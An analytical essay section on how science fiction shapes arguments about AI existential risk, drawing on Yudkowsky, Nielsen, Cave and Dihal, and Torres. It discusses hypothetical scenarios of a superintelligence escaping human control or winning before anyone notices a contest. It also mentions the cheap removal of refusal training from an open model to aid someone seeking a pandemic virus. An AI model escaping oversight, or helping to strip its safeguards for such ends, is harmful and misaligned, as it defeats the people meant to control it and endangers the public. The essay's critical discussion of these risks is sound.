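Critics of AI-risk writing often claim more broadly that it inherits its whole outlook from fiction and futurism. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that the pursuit of superintelligence and much of the fear of it come from the same family of movements, which includes transhumanism. Many people in those movements hope to fill the galaxies with human or digital minds. Anyone with that hope will naturally see it as an enormous loss if a machine takes the galaxies first.

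Yudkowsky's early reading and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* both fit this account. Torres's history helps to explain why probes appear in these arguments and why losing the chance to settle other stars matters so much in them. It is much less useful for judging whether an AI could escape, and someone who doesn't care about other galaxies still has a reason to worry about Wiener's machine.

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction about AI and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. One pair is the hope of using AI to dominate others and the fear that it will rise up against its makers. They argued that such visions can be quite detached from the real technology and still affect how people develop and regulate it. In a survey of the British public they conducted with Kate Coughlan, a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

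This is some evidence that stories affect expectations, but the survey measured what people believed and couldn't establish whether their ideas about robots came from films, newspapers or toys. Nobody seems to have tested whether probe stories in particular change what readers expect from AI.

Nielsen (2025), who shares the worry, makes a more specific criticism in *ASI existential risk*, complaining that some writing on the subject may confuse "narratively plausible fiction with fact". A detailed scenario is especially prone to this, because each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. A defender can fairly reply that there are many other routes to the same disaster, but then has to argue for those routes as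 well and can't rely on how convincing one story feels.

### Does the origin matter?

The usual answer to these critics is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. John Brunner imagined computer worms in fiction before the Morris worm spread, and Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the Earth before anyone launched one. But one reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people remember such successes and forget the failures, such as space pirates who have robots but navigate with slide rules.

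Yudkowsky had warned against using fiction as evidence long before most of these critics wrote. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he named the fallacy in a 2003 talk. In his 2007 essay, he complained that more than half the time, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots when the subject was advanced AI. They treated the films as if they were history from another planet and asked whether the same thing would happen here, even though they didn't believe the films were true.

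His main objection is to how people come to consider a possibility. He described the future in *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits are enough to pick out one from about 10³⁰. The first 98 bits cut the list to four, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach a short list. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules has skipped that step and taken the question from a scriptwriter.

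This weakens the reply about origins. If fiction drew people's attention to one possibility, they may have found good arguments for it while overlooking many others that deserved as much attention. The arguments are still as good as they were, but widespread discussion of this danger is poor evidence that it is the most likely one.

Yudkowsky admitted to making the same mistake. During a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited a Vinge character who had such a link but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character.

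Giving up science fiction might not help, though. A reply in the discussion of his essay argued that people who never read it tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks. Someone who has read about a hundred different futures at least knows that the future could take other forms.

The association with fiction can also make people underrate a danger. The reader who was writing about killing machines had given a talk on berserkers and noticed that some of the audience didn't take the subject seriously, though they might worry about more ordinary existential risks. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* asked its author to call Vinge a "professor of computer science" because people so often dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

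### Danger without a rogue machine

Nielsen, a physicist, thinks a similar mistake affects the whole debate. Many people conclude that AI poses no existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. He argues that this doesn't follow, because the main danger is the power such a machine would give to whoever controlled it.

Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The AI company can train its model to refuse, but militaries and others will want models without such limits, and people can remove the limits from models they download. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. If there is a cheap "recipe for ruin" to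 discover, a perfectly obedient AI could find it for someone who wants to use it.

Nielsen doesn't deny that an AI might go rogue, but he objects to treating that as the question on which everything depends. He also thinks this emphasis has drawn talented people into alignment, the work of making AIs do what their makers intend. In his view, alignment makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the development of dangerous abilities. He compares these people to a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics, starts lifting weights to strengthen weak arms, and never stops lifting.

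His first point is convincing as logic, though he gives no figures for how many people make this mistake. His second is more doubtful, because although alignment work has probably helped to sell AI, somebody has to do it anyway if a rogue superintelligence is at all likely. His comparison allows for this, since a swimmer does need strong arms.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about whoever launches the first probes is of the same kind, because those probes would do exactly what their makers wanted.

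### Where the picture misleads

Saberhagen's berserkers are built to kill, so nobody in the stories has to wonder whether they are dangerous. Wiener's bottle factory isn't hostile to anyone, and its owner would see only excellent production figures until he tried to sell the bottles. A reader who learned about dangerous machines from Saberhagen may watch for hostility and overlook a machine that is doing too much of what people asked.

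Stories also need a contest. Yudkowsky complained that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, when a superintelligence might win before anyone knew there was a fight. He quoted Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity went extinct without warning. Saberhagen's humans lose ships and planets but usually get another chance, and his series could hardly have run for more than forty years otherwise.

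The launch of a probe is also misleading because it suggests a single moment when people lose control. Nielsen asks whether anyone could switch off Facebook or X, even if they were doing more harm than good. So many people depend on them, and so many powerful interests profit from them, that switching them off may never be easy. The NASA team had made much the same point about the Social Security Administration.

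People can also give up control deliberately. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, built to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Like a berserker, it was meant to carry out its makers' orders after they were gone, though it couldn't copy itself, travel to another star or think.
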